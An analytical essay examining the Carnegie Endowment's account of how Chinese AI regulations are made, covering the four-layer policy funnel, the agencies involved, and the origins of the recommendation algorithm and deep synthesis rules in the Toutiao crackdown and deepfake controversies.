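# Carnegie's account of how China makes its AI regulations

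## The Carnegie papers and the Chinese rules they study

China began issuing binding national rules on artificial intelligence in 2021, before any other country had detailed rules of that kind in force. The first covered recommendation algorithms, which pick what people see in a news app or social media feed. Rules on deepfakes and then on chatbots followed within two years. Since 2022 a small group of researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, has argued that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers did much to shape these rules, while Xi Jinping and other leaders of the Chinese Communist Party set a general direction and the limits of what anyone could propose. Observers abroad often assume that the leaders order such rules directly, which the Carnegie researchers say is mostly wrong.

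Matt Sheehan wrote most of the account. According to his Carnegie Endowment page, he lived in China from 2010 to 2016, worked there as a correspondent for the World Post, and later led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank. He reads Mandarin, which matters because the argument depends on Chinese newspapers, think tank reports and draft regulations. His main co-author since 2025 is Scott Singer, who has a doctorate in international relations from Oxford. According to Singer's Carnegie page, he was also lead writer of the report that informed SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. Sheehan and Singer co-direct Carnegie's *China AI Initiative*.

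Singer convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, and Sheehan has argued for official ones. A picture of Chinese rulemaking as open to argument, including from abroad, suits that work, which is a reason to check it against the evidence. The papers give enough detail to do so.

### Two errors about Chinese rules

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), the main statement of the account, Sheehan objects to two habits in Western commentary. Some commentators dismiss the rules as meaningless, arguing that Xi and the Party can disregard their own regulations whenever they like. Others cite the rules merely to make a case in American politics. Sheehan's example is Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, who in 2023 called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a rival "write the rules of the road".

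In response to the dismissal, Sheehan grants that the Party has this power but points out that companies still have to build products that meet the requirements. Those products are then used in other countries, so Chinese rules could affect what a language model will say in Indonesia or how a self-driving car behaves in Europe.

This reply works only if companies comply, and later evidence on that is mixed. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) report that the early rules pushed platforms to add a switch for turning off algorithmic recommendations. They also concede that many provisions, such as an order to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The sceptics' objection therefore holds for some clauses, but not for the regulations as a whole.

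Sheehan thinks leading the world in AI regulation is only a "nice-to-have" for China, whereas Schumer's worry assumes it is Beijing's goal. Sheehan's best evidence is what the regulators chose to tackle first. Recommendation algorithms were a minor theme in international debates about AI, and "deep synthesis", the subject of the second regulation, was a term unknown outside China. A government seeking global influence would have started with other topics. Chinese policy specialists also described going first as a difficulty, because they had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, which was running late. This argument seems persuasive for the first two regulations, but it is weaker for chatbots, which people around the world were debating by 2023.

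Sheehan still uses some of the language of rivalry. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), he tells American readers that if they want to compete with China for leadership in AI governance, they need to know what they are competing against.

### The publications, and the paper that is missing

The account starts with Sheehan's short commentary *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, dated January 4, 2022. It describes three Chinese bodies pursuing three approaches to AI: binding rules for online algorithms, technical testing and certification, and ethical principles. Biometric Update covered the commentary that week in *Chinese regulators vying to be the hub of control over AI* and remarked that not a lot was being written on the topic. Sheehan and Du added a commentary on the algorithm registry, a government database in which developers must file information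 about certain algorithms. Carnegie put both pieces under the heading "Reverse Engineering Chinese AI Governance", after Sheehan's method of splitting a finished regulation into its parts and tracing each part to its origin.

Carnegie's account comes mostly from two long papers. The first, published on July 10, 2023, gives an overview of the rules and presents a "policy funnel" with four layers: real-world events, Party ideology, a "world of ideas" where experts and companies argue, and the bureaucracies. In the second, published on February 27, 2024, Sheehan applies the method to the regulations on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis.

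Both papers mention a planned third, which was to examine the debates behind the 2023 regulation on generative AI, the technology used in ChatGPT and similar systems, and what those debates suggest about future policy. It does not seem to have appeared. The China AI Initiative's page features the second paper but no third, and Sheehan's own website does not list one either, although the selection of work there extends to 2026. The closest substitute is the *Crossroads* paper of July 17, 2025, in which Singer and Sheehan cover eight years of policy and attribute the swings between control and growth to China's economy and its confidence in its own technology. They give a few paragraphs to how the generative AI rules were made.

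The generative AI rules are the only one of the three cases that Carnegie never studied in full. The gap matters because the Asia Society, in *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, ranks them as the most important Chinese regulation of general-purpose AI.

Carnegie instead published a series of shorter pieces, many on whether China worries about catastrophic risks from AI. The first was Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, published on August 27, 2024. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) followed on June 16 with a study of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions launched that February as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. On October 16, Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) analyzed the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0,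 a non-binding catalogue of risks and countermeasures.

Three pieces from 2026 bring the account up to date:

- On February 26, Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, examined draft rules for chatbots that act as friends or partners. Five agencies issued the final rules on April 10, with effect from July 15, according to the newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.
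- On July 23, Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposed that each country work on the safety of its own systems and share some of what it learns. He also summed up how Chinese regulation had grown from controls on online content to labels for AI-generated material, companion chatbots and the first safeguards for AI agents.
- On November 19, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, compared the hostile official reaction to American proposals for slowing AI development with the reaction of Chinese technology and policy circles, which they found sceptical but less dismissive.

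### What Sheehan studies and what he leaves out

"AI" and "governance" are both broad terms, so Sheehan limits his study to national policy documents that explicitly and primarily aim to regulate or govern AI or algorithms. He excludes the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which affects AI developers but has a wider purpose. He also excludes local regulations, such as city rules for autonomous vehicles, and national plans meant to stimulate the AI industry. He makes an exception for one such plan, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, because it contains a timetable for writing AI regulations up to 2030.

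The second paper has a narrower scope. In it, Sheehan describes the series as a study of regulations that one agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, drafted for public-facing online algorithms and generative AI.

The choice is sensible, since these were China's most concrete rules, but it biases the results. This agency exists to control online content, so a study of its regulations will find that content control drives Chinese AI policy and that this agency leads it. Someone who started with medical AI or self-driving cars might well find other motives and another ministry in charge. Sheehan partly acknowledges this when he writes that the agency's lead may weaken as regulation moves away from online content.

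### The Party, the government and the agencies

The Communist Party and the government rule China together, and they interlock so closely that Sheehan often writes of a single "party-state". The Party sets political priorities. Xi Jinping heads it as general secretary and is also the country's president. The Party's Central Committee, one of its highest decision-making bodies, can approve an issue for regulation. In the government, the State Council, roughly equivalent to the US Cabinet, sits above the ministries, and the National People's Congress is the legislature. Neither the State Council nor the Congress helped make the early AI regulations, but a comprehensive national AI law would have to go through both.

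Below them, several agencies share the field and compete for it.

The **Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)** regulates the internet, data and AI, and it drafted all three regulations in Sheehan's study. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, writes many of the technical documents that set out in detail how companies should comply.

The **Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)** co-signed the regulations on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. Much of its influence on AI comes through a think tank it supervises, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), whose specialists have worked closely with the CAC. CAICT also tests AI systems with the AI Industry Alliance, a government-sponsored industry body, and issued its first certificates for "trustworthy" facial recognition in November 2021.

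The **Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST)** coordinated the 2017 plan, and an expert committee attached to it produced principles for AI ethics in 2019 and 2021. Sheehan compared three approaches in 2022 and judged MOST's the lightest, because it relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. MOST signed neither of the first two regulations.

Three other agencies signed some of the rules. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, co-signed those on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. Of the two, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) signed only the recommendation algorithm rules, which have clauses on unfair pricing and competition. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, entered AI regulation in 2023 as the second signatory of the generative AI rules. Singer and Sheehan attach a lot of importance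 to that position, because the order of signatures is one measure of an agency's influence in China.

### The three regulations

In each case the CAC published a draft under its own name, and other agencies joined for the final version.

| Regulation | Draft | Final version | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 27, 2021 | Signed December 31, 2021; in force March 1, 2022 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, SAMR |
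| Deep synthesis | January 28, 2022 | Signed November 25, 2022; in force January 10, 2023 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security |
| Generative AI | April 11, 2023 | Interim measures, July 2023 | CAC, NDRC and five others |

Sheehan's early papers date the first two regulations to 2021 and 2022, when they were signed, while the *Crossroads* paper dates them to 2022 and 2023, when they took effect.

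The **recommendation rules**, which never use the words "artificial intelligence", contain an odd mixture of requirements. Platforms must step in by hand to make sure their lists of trending topics fit "mainstream value orientations". Users gain the right to switch off algorithmic recommendations and to delete the tags a platform uses to profile them. Companies whose algorithms set workers' schedules must protect those workers' pay and rest.

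The **deep synthesis rules** cover text, images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. All such content must carry a digital watermark, and content that could mislead the public must also carry a conspicuous label. Users must register under their real names. A service that lets people edit someone's face or voice must remind them to get that person's consent. The rules also forbid producing "fake news". The agencies signed this regulation five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the CAC soon decided it needed another regulation.

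The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures was much stricter than the final version issued in July. It required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and whatever their systems generated had to be true and accurate. No developer could promise that, because language models learn from millions of web pages and sometimes make things up. Sheehan's first paper came out just before the July version, so its analysis of the measures concerns the draft, and Carnegie later added a note to explain this. The paper is therefore not a reliable source for what Chinese law requires of chatbots, because the draft rules it describes never took effect.

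### Safety, security and the word *anquan*

All three regulations require developers to file information in the algorithm registry and complete a "security self-assessment". The Chinese word translated as "security", *anquan*, can equally mean "safety". Chinese officials and scientists use it for protecting AI models from hackers, keeping politically sensitive material offline, and preventing advanced AI from escaping human control. An English report that China now requires "AI safety" assessments could therefore be referring to censorship.

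The meaning of *anquan* is often clear from context. Sheehan notes that the assessments in the first two regulations served to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. When Party leaders called for AI to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, he took them to mean national security and sovereign control over the technology. Where the meaning is unclear, he translates the word as "safety/security".

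Researchers disagree about how far the term's official meaning has shifted. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, cites Sheehan for the view that policy documents have begun to use the term for existential risks as well, but replies that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI still differ in fundamental ways. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a word can gain a new meaning and keep its old ones. Framework 2.0, published two months after that reply, covers both politically unwelcome content and loss of human control over AI, and Sheehan and Singer expect content to remain prominent.

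## The four-layer model and the method behind it

The 2026 rules on companion chatbots are a useful example to follow through the four layers of the policy funnel because Sheehan developed the model three years earlier, so it was not based on them.

### What happens in each layer

The process starts with what Sheehan calls the spark, a change outside government that creates a problem needing a response. It may be a new technical ability, a new business model or a shift in social conditions. For companion chatbots, the spark came largely from abroad. A Florida mother sued Character.ai and Google after the suicide of her teenage son, who had become attached to an AI character. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy discussions often cited the case, although no incident in China had been as well publicized. The layer of real-world events also includes background conditions, such as economic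 growth and China's standing in AI, which affect how burdensome a rule the government will accept.

Carnegie's later work gives those background conditions much more weight. In the *Crossroads* paper, Singer and Sheehan argue that growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 made it seem that the economy could withstand a crackdown on technology companies. In 2022 growth fell to 3.1 percent and ChatGPT showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind, so the leaders eased regulation. This explains how strict the rules were at a given time, whereas the 2023 model is mostly about where their contents came from. The two accounts are compatible, but the later one attributes more of the outcome to the leaders and the economy, and less to the experts.

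In the layer of Party ideology, officials decide whether an event is a problem and what kind of problem it is. Sheehan uses "ideology" loosely to cover formal doctrine, Xi's own priorities and the Party's general worldview. For example, the Party saw a news app that gives readers whatever they like to click on as a threat to its power to choose the headlines, though the app could also be seen as a commercial success. By the time a problem leaves this layer, it has an official description and some solutions have been ruled out.

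This layer is hard to find in the companion chatbot case. Singer and Sheehan cite no speech by Xi and no Party text on the subject. They point instead to the state's long habit of protecting children from screens. It limits the hours minors can spend on video games, bans phones during school and makes mobile internet providers offer a "minor mode". That counts as ideology only in Sheehan's loose sense. He also concedes in his 2024 paper that deepfakes never went through a period of rigorous ideological analysis, so this layer seems to have little effect on how some problems are handled.

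Scholars, AI scientists, journalists, think tanks and corporate lobbyists then argue over the problem in the world of ideas. They supply terms, definitions, technical tests and proposed provisions, and their debate also leads to some proposals being dropped. The draft companion rules, for instance, covered AI that engages in "emotional interaction" but did not define when a conversation becomes emotional. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the standards committee TC260, proposed three criteria: the system actively recognizes the user's emotions, it changes its answers based on what it detects, and it writes in a "structured empathetic style". Under his proposal, a conversation that met two of these would fall under the rules.

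How freely people can argue depends on the subject. They have almost no room to debate Taiwan but have had a good deal of room to debate AI. Sheehan suggests this is because AI questions are technical, and because they are so new that ministries and state-owned companies have not spent decades defending positions on them. If he is right, the room for debate should shrink as AI becomes more important to the economy and national security. In 2025, Singer and Sheehan already thought AI companies might become more hesitant to depart from the Party's unstated norms.

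Finally, the bureaucracies turn some of these proposals into law. The agency drafting the text consults the others before finalizing it. The result is a regulation and, increasingly, a technical standard containing the details. For example, TC260 called for submissions on a standard for companion chatbots while the CAC was still revising the draft rules.

### A funnel that runs in both directions

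Sheehan calls the layers porous and writes that regulations "pinball forward and backward" between them. The layers' order and importance vary with the issue, and he thinks most of the activity on AI has so far taken place in the world of ideas and the bureaucracies. In the 2024 paper he adds that the process is "often ad hoc".

The companion rules developed this way. Framework 2.0, which TC260 helped produce, listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk three months before the CAC published its draft. Hong's proposal came after the draft and suggested how to fill a gap in it. The early regulations fit the funnel even less. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and by December 2020 it had got both onto a Central Committee list of issues that needed legislation. This is nearly the reverse of the order in the diagram, because the agency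 first put the experts to work and then gave the Party leadership an agenda.

These qualifications make the model more realistic but also hard to refute. If a problem can pass through the layers in any order and can skip one, hardly any sequence of events would contradict the model. The funnel is more useful as a list of places to look for a rule's origins. The testable part is Sheehan's claim that experts and mid-level officials supplied most of the specific content and top leaders supplied little.

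### What Xi Jinping does

Many foreign observers credit Xi with every rule because he has succeeded in concentrating power. Sheehan accepts that Xi intervenes in details when he cares about an issue. Xi gave feedback on plans to crack down on private tutoring, and he decided to cancel Ant Group's stock market listing after Jack Ma, the founder of its affiliate Alibaba, criticized the government. He also tied himself to the "Zero COVID" lockdowns.

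In Sheehan's view, Xi sets the "direction of travel" on AI and acts as the final check. Officials work on the issues he prioritizes, and no agency will adopt a rule that directly contradicts his stated wishes. In a 2018 speech, for example, Xi said that China must ensure AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, but left others to work out what that would require.

Sheehan offers three pieces of evidence that Xi has not shaped the rules himself. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields, but they did not do so for the AI regulations. The texts also lack the usual marks of his interventions, which Sheehan describes as "a hard-line, uncompromising approach to complex policy trade-offs". And Sheehan can often trace individual provisions to think tanks or academics.

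State media are usually quick to credit Xi, so their silence is some evidence that he was not involved. But leaders can make important decisions about AI without announcing them. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), reports that after ChatGPT came out, the top leadership put the NDRC, the economic planning commission, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the ministries and never announced it.

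The argument from style is weaker. Sheehan's picture of a typical Xi intervention comes from cases that became famous partly because they were harsh, so a mild intervention would go unnoticed. The test also fits poorly with the generative AI draft of April 2023. The draft required everything a chatbot generates to be true and accurate, which is very strict, yet Singer and Sheehan attribute it to regulators following their usual approach.

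The traced provisions are the best of the three, although they show who had an idea and not who approved it. Xi could also have great influence without working on a draft. The CAC serves as the office of a Party commission that he once chaired and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Sheehan writes that the bodies above the ministries matter for political direction and approval but are "not usually in the weeds" of regulatory requirements. But officials who work that close to Xi have good reason to guess what he wants before they start writing. Sheehan's claim holds up best as a narrow claim about who writes the rules, and it does not show that Xi has little power over them.

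Sheehan also limited the claim to the period up to 2023, and Xi has said more about AI since. He warned a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks. In July 2026 he attended Shanghai's World AI Conference in person for the first time and gave his most detailed speech on AI. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) highlights a strong closing passage on the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The speech still gave no instructions for any particular regulation, which fits the picture of a leader who sets the direction. Sheehan expects people throughout the system to quote it to support their own goals, in regulatory fights and even grant applications.

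### Tracing a rule back to its sources

Sheehan reverse engineers a regulation by looking for the earliest trace of each term, concept and requirement in it, and for the people who brought each one into the rule. He relies on several kinds of evidence, which differ a lot in what they can prove.

Because state-run newspapers communicate the Party's priorities, Sheehan often begins by looking for the first articles in them that use a distinctive phrase. He treats the number of later mentions as a rough measure of the Party's interest. The Chinese term for "algorithmic recommendation" appeared in an article every couple of months between 2014 and 2016, mostly in passing. In 2017 it became common in articles attacking a popular news app. A strength of this method is that anyone with access to the newspapers can repeat the search. But it only shows when the official press took up an idea, and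 the idea may be older.

The technique also needs a phrase that keeps its meaning. The standard formula for keeping AI "always under human control", which Xi used in his 2026 speech, has done so. Sheehan believes it first appeared in a 2021 set of ethical norms, written by an expert committee attached to the science ministry. It then appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. If Sheehan is correct, Xi was repeating words that advisers had written. The word "controllable" would be a much worse guide. In the 2010s officials used it for a vague idea of state control over technology. Since the early 2020s it has sometimes meant human control over AI, and people now also use it for industrial systems. Counting the word would mix these meanings.

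Sheehan also compares the published draft of a regulation with the final version. This shows roughly when a change was made, and a new signatory may suggest who wanted it. The final recommendation rules added a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, and the market regulator, SAMR, was a new signatory. Sheehan infers that SAMR asked for the ban. This is very plausible, since SAMR was running a campaign against monopolies at the time, but he cites no document or witness.

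Comparing versions of a regulation cannot explain the origin of anything already in the first published draft. This affects one of Sheehan's best-known examples, the article that protects workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. He introduces it while discussing additions made between the draft and the final version, but later in the same paper he writes that the August 2021 draft already included such protections. If so, the explanation of their origin has to rest on the sequence of earlier events and on interviews.

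Those interviews are the 2024 paper's most direct evidence of causation. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that a magazine article about delivery workers, and the public anger that followed, had led to the provisions. He does not name the advisers or say how many he spoke to. Regulators may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, so each expert sees only part of the process. Advisers may also prefer an account in which outsiders like them made a difference.

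Sheehan is more explicit in his newsletter about how reliable his interview evidence is. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* (2026) traces much of the official concern about unemployment to a 2024 dispute over driverless taxis in Wuhan. Sheehan is fairly confident about this because several influential policy people told him so independently, at different times. He had also heard that taxi drivers paralyzed the service by repeatedly booking and cancelling rides, but he searched for a record of this and found none. He labels it a rumor that Vice Premier He Lifeng commissioned a study of AI and jobs.

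The Wuhan case shows why the method needs interviews. Sheehan told aiproem, in *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies*, that he had "totally missed" the incident when it happened. But members of a small policy community talk to one another, and several may have heard the same explanation from the same person. Their matching accounts would then be weaker evidence than matching accounts from people who had never met.

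Sheehan has also asked groups of about a dozen Chinese policy specialists to rank the risks of AI. Jobs ranked sixth out of seven in early 2024 and second in early 2026. He calls these exercises "very unscientific" and warns of selection bias. The jump is still large enough to note, particularly because concern about jobs also grew in policy documents and state media.

Sheehan fills some of the remaining gaps with obscure working documents. In 2020 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) posted slides about a committee that had spent a year studying recommendation algorithms and deepfakes for the CAC. The slides predate the regulations, so nobody could have written them to fit the outcome. They show what the committee worked on, but not whether the CAC used its work. Sheehan concludes only that the committee gave the agency a chance to learn about the technologies and try out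 possible rules.

The user manual for the algorithm registry is good evidence of how the registry works in practice, but it contains little about who thought of it. Its screenshots show that companies must tell the CAC whether their input data contains biometric or identity information, and must list the datasets they trained on. The regulation itself requires much less, and most of what companies file stays private.

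### What the method can miss

The two regulations that Carnegie has studied in full moved through the funnel "in near unison", as Sheehan puts it, so the second is hardly an independent test of what he found in the first. Most of the drafting also took place in private, and Sheehan sometimes has to guess which bureau wrote a draft from the address for public comments.

A more serious problem is that reverse engineering starts from provisions that made it into a rule. For each one, a patient researcher will usually find a scholar, journalist or company that proposed something similar earlier. Ideas that regulators rejected leave no trace in the text. If officials had ignored fifty proposals for each one they accepted, the method would produce much the same history. It also misses proposals that people kept to themselves because they knew the Party would not tolerate them. The method can show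 that outsiders sometimes shape a rule, but not how often they do or how tightly the Party limits them.

One remedy would be to collect proposals while a rule is still open and see which survive. Singer and Sheehan came closer to this in February 2026, when the CAC was taking comments on the companion chatbot draft. The draft would have required companies to get each user's separate consent before training models on their conversations. They called this requirement a "prime candidate" for softening or removal, because almost all the companies rely on such data. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final rules were softer overall but stricter on child protection. The overall softening fits their forecast, and they had made no prediction about the stricter rules for children.

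It is also hard to tell whether a source influenced officials or gave them a justification for something they already wanted. Sheehan finds two possible origins for the algorithm registry. Liu Deliang, a legal academic, called for one in 2016, and an expert whom the CAC later consulted pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies. But the CAC had already set up a registry for blockchains in 2019, and Chinese authorities have long kept registers of everything from construction projects to books. The agency may have built the algorithm registry without hearing of either Liu or New York's directory, and Sheehan leaves the question open.

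The case for influence is stronger when the borrowed term or idea is unusual. State media had never used the term "deep synthesis" before Tencent's research institute promoted it in 2020, so regulators very probably got it from Tencent, directly or through others, though Sheehan calls its path into the drafting a "mystery". Protection for workers is a much more common idea, and it suited the "common prosperity" campaign against inequality that Xi was running at the time. Someone who believes that Chinese policy comes from the top could credit the campaign instead of the journalists, and Sheehan counts the campaign among the influences.

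## How a technology becomes a target for regulation

Sheehan uses the first two layers of the funnel, real-world events and Party ideology, to explain why the Chinese state came to see recommendation algorithms and face-swapping software as problems when it did. News apps had been using recommendation algorithms for about five years before officials began to punish one of the apps, and face-swapping software had been around for more than a year when legislators took an interest in it.

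### Toutiao and the missing editor

Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), usually shortened to Toutiao, is a news app that ByteDance launched in 2012, years before the company created TikTok. It tracks what each reader opens and fills that reader's feed with similar items. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. According to TechNode's *Chinese state media criticizes AI-driven news distribution, naming Toutiao* (2017), 175 million people used it each month that year, for an average of 76 minutes a day.

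In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, gave an interview to the business magazine *Caijing*. He said that media organizations have to educate people and promote values, and that Toutiao did neither because it was not a media organization. He said its job was to distribute information efficiently and give users what they wanted, even if that was vulgar. He also rejected the idea that it needed an editor-in-chief.

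Ten months earlier, Xi had visited *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, and said that the media must "love the Party, protect the Party and serve the Party" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). Zhang probably thought that such demands on the press did not apply to his platform. *People's Daily* responded to him in an editorial on December 23, which did not name Toutiao but used his phrase and said that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

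The paper returned to the subject in July 2017 with a commentary called "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms". Most of it is a complaint about quality. Its author wrote that once you open one article, the app floods your screen with more of the same. China Media Project (2017), which translated the piece, suspected there was another worry, that readers could now filter out the messages the authorities wanted them to absorb.

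From September 18 to 20, the paper's website ran three attacks on recommendation algorithms in three days:

- The first article blamed the spread of vulgar content on the replacement of human editors by software.
- The second argued that algorithms trapped readers in an "information cocoon" with no views but their own. A Chinese commentary from 2022, translated as CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, traces this idea to the American scholar Cass Sunstein. The Party's newspaper was thus defending guided news with an American argument for hearing different viewpoints.
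- The third accused Toutiao of violating copyright and ended by asking the government to improve its regulations.

In August the national office against pornography had already fined Toutiao and two other news sites and suspended some of their channels, according to China Daily's *In Brief (Page 4)* (2017). In December the Beijing branch of the CAC called in Toutiao's managers and froze six of its channels for 24 hours. The official reasons were pornography and publishing news without a licence, according to Xinhua's *China punishes news apps for spreading porn* (2017). Toutiao then replaced its social news feed with a "New Era" channel, named after one of Xi's slogans. It also suspended more than 1,000 accounts, according to Radio Free Asia's *Two Chinese News Apps Suspended*.

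Despite these gestures, the national broadcasting regulator ordered Toutiao and the video app Kuaishou to clean up their content on April 4, 2018. Five days later, several Android app stores removed four news apps on official orders. Toutiao, which had over 95 million daily users, got the longest ban, three weeks, according to Caixin Global's *Four News Apps Removed Amid Tightening Content Crackdown* (2018). The authorities also made ByteDance permanently close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for sharing jokes.

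At about four in the morning on April 11, Zhang published an apology. He wrote that technology had to be guided by "the core values of socialism", as translated in Bloomberg's *China Freezes Out Tencent, Toutiao Apps as Crackdown Widens* (2018). He promised to increase the content review staff from 6,000 to 10,000 and to strengthen the role of the editor-in-chief, though he had said sixteen months earlier that Toutiao did not need one.

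Officials had good, ordinary reasons to act against news apps. Toutiao had carried misleading medical advertisements, and an employee of another app told Sheehan that when monthly user numbers dipped, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds. But Sheehan thinks the main reason was that the apps weakened the Party's control of the news. Since 1949 the Party had largely decided which stories were prominent. Private newspapers and websites made this harder, but someone could always be held responsible for running a story. At Toutiao an algorithm chose the stories, and it chose different ones for each reader, so the country no longer had one set of headlines.

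Officials cited pornography and missing licences as the reasons for the penalties, so Sheehan's explanation needs other support, the best of which is Zhang's apology. Bandurski (2018), in *Tech shame in the new era*, notes that Zhang promised to distribute more content from "authoritative media", meaning media the Party controls. That would be a strange remedy for pornography, but it makes sense if officials were worried that readers had stopped seeing Party news. One user told Laskai, in *Arguing with Robots*, that Toutiao's biggest appeal was that it filtered out the "brainwashing media".

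The conflict was also commercial. Meng and Dai report in *China's king of titillating content Jinri Toutiao issues apology* that Zhang told investors his audience fell sharply whenever the company tested more serious material, such as international affairs or science. Whatever its founder believed, an app that chose content by what its readers preferred would therefore tend to show them less of what the Party wanted them to read.

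The Party did not object to personalized news itself. A study published by the Columbia Journalism Review, based on interviews with 26 people at 19 Chinese news and technology organizations, found that state-sponsored media also used personalization to win attention.

### The face-swap video

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone on Reddit who, in late 2017, used AI to put the faces of female celebrities onto performers in pornographic films. Chinese state media first mentioned the technology in August 2018, when *Science and Technology Daily* covered an American military research project to detect fake videos.

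In February 2019 a man who called himself "Face Change Bro" posted clips from a 1994 television drama, *The Legend of the Condor Heroes*, in which he had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of Yang Mi, a bigger star. Some viewers joked that the fake Yang Mi acted better than the real one, according to the South China Morning Post's *China is waking up to the problem of deepfakes*. But people also argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI, and the man soon took the clips down. He said he had wanted to make the technology better known and protect celebrities from forgeries. By the next evening a hashtag about his statement had more than 240 million views, Sixth Tone reported.

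Sheehan found that almost every early Chinese state media article on deepfakes cited American research. *Beijing Youth Daily* used a video explainer from the Carnegie Endowment itself, and others cited work at New York University or a fake Barack Obama speech that BuzzFeed had helped to make. Sheehan takes this as a sign that Chinese policy debate is open to foreign ideas, even from a rival.

The citations are weaker evidence that the United States influenced the rules. Deepfakes appeared there first, so most of the available research was American, and a reporter would naturally cite it. American examples may still have affected how officials saw the danger, because a fake video of a president is a more obvious political threat than a costume drama with an actor's face swapped.

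The legislature had already begun reviewing the part of China's draft civil code on personality rights, which include a person's right to control the use of their image, in August 2018 (China Daily, 2020). On April 20, 2019, two months after the video, legislators received a new version that banned using technology to distort another person's image or imitate their voice. Senior legislator Shen Chunyao said "some authorities" had asked for the change because misuse of AI could harm national security and the public interest as well as individuals (Cao, 2019, *Altering faces via AI deepfake may be outlawed*). The public had talked mostly about actors and copyright, so officials seem to have added the concern about national security themselves.

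Sheehan writes that the amendments were formally adopted in June 2019, which appears to be a mistake. According to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Seeks Public Comments on Draft Healthcare Law* (2019), a third draft of the same part was open for public comment until September 26, and the legislature did not pass the civil code until the end of May 2020. Sheehan uses the case to show how quickly the party-state responds to online discussion. The party-state proposed a rule within two months, but the rule took more than a year to become law. The process would have been slower if a suitable bill had not already been open.

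### Two stopgap rules and the Central Committee's list

In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release. Users and journalists worried about privacy and misinformation, and reporters asked the CAC's deputy director whether the agency would regulate it. In November the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued rules on online audio and video. The rules banned using deep learning to make or spread "fake news" and required conspicuous labels on false audio and video made with it. The CAC warned that such technology could create "political risks", according to *Fighting Fakes*, a short news item on the rules.

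Sheehan thinks the audio and video rules were probably a "slapdash response" to Zao. The rules were unclear about which applications they covered and what a label had to look like. Even so, an analysis that the CAC reposted on its website praised the agency for meeting the "urgent demands of the broad masses of people".

A month later the CAC issued a much broader regulation on what it called the online content ecosystem. It sorted content into material to encourage, discourage or ban, and required platforms to use their recommendation systems accordingly. Platforms also had to intervene manually so that lists of trending topics showed politically desirable content. The regulation gave users a "right to make selections" but did not explain it. The 2021 recommendation rules later gave this right a practical meaning by letting users turn recommendations off.

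Direct punishment continued alongside formal rules. Wang and Woo reported for Reuters that the CAC penalized Toutiao again during a later campaign, for content that "disrupted the online ecosystem order".

The pandemic then slowed work on both technologies for much of 2020. In December the Party's Central Committee published an outline for building a "rule of law-based society" by 2025. In a very long list of tasks, its section on internet law includes recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the problems that needed rules. This gave the CAC political backing for the regulations it drafted over the next thirteen months. The CAC had dropped the word "deepfake" from the deep synthesis draft by the time it published it in January 2022, but an accompanying article presented the rules as a response to the Central Committee's call.

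Sheehan counts the outline as a success for the CAC's "policy entrepreneurship", meaning its efforts to get an issue or proposal adopted as policy. In his account, the CAC made itself the main regulator for both technologies between 2017 and 2020 and then got them onto the Central Committee's agenda. It had punished companies, issued two sets of rules and set up a technical committee to study the subject. It also seems to have gained ground on a rival, the broadcasting regulator, which co-signed the 2019 audio and video rules but neither the recommendation rules nor the deep synthesis rules.

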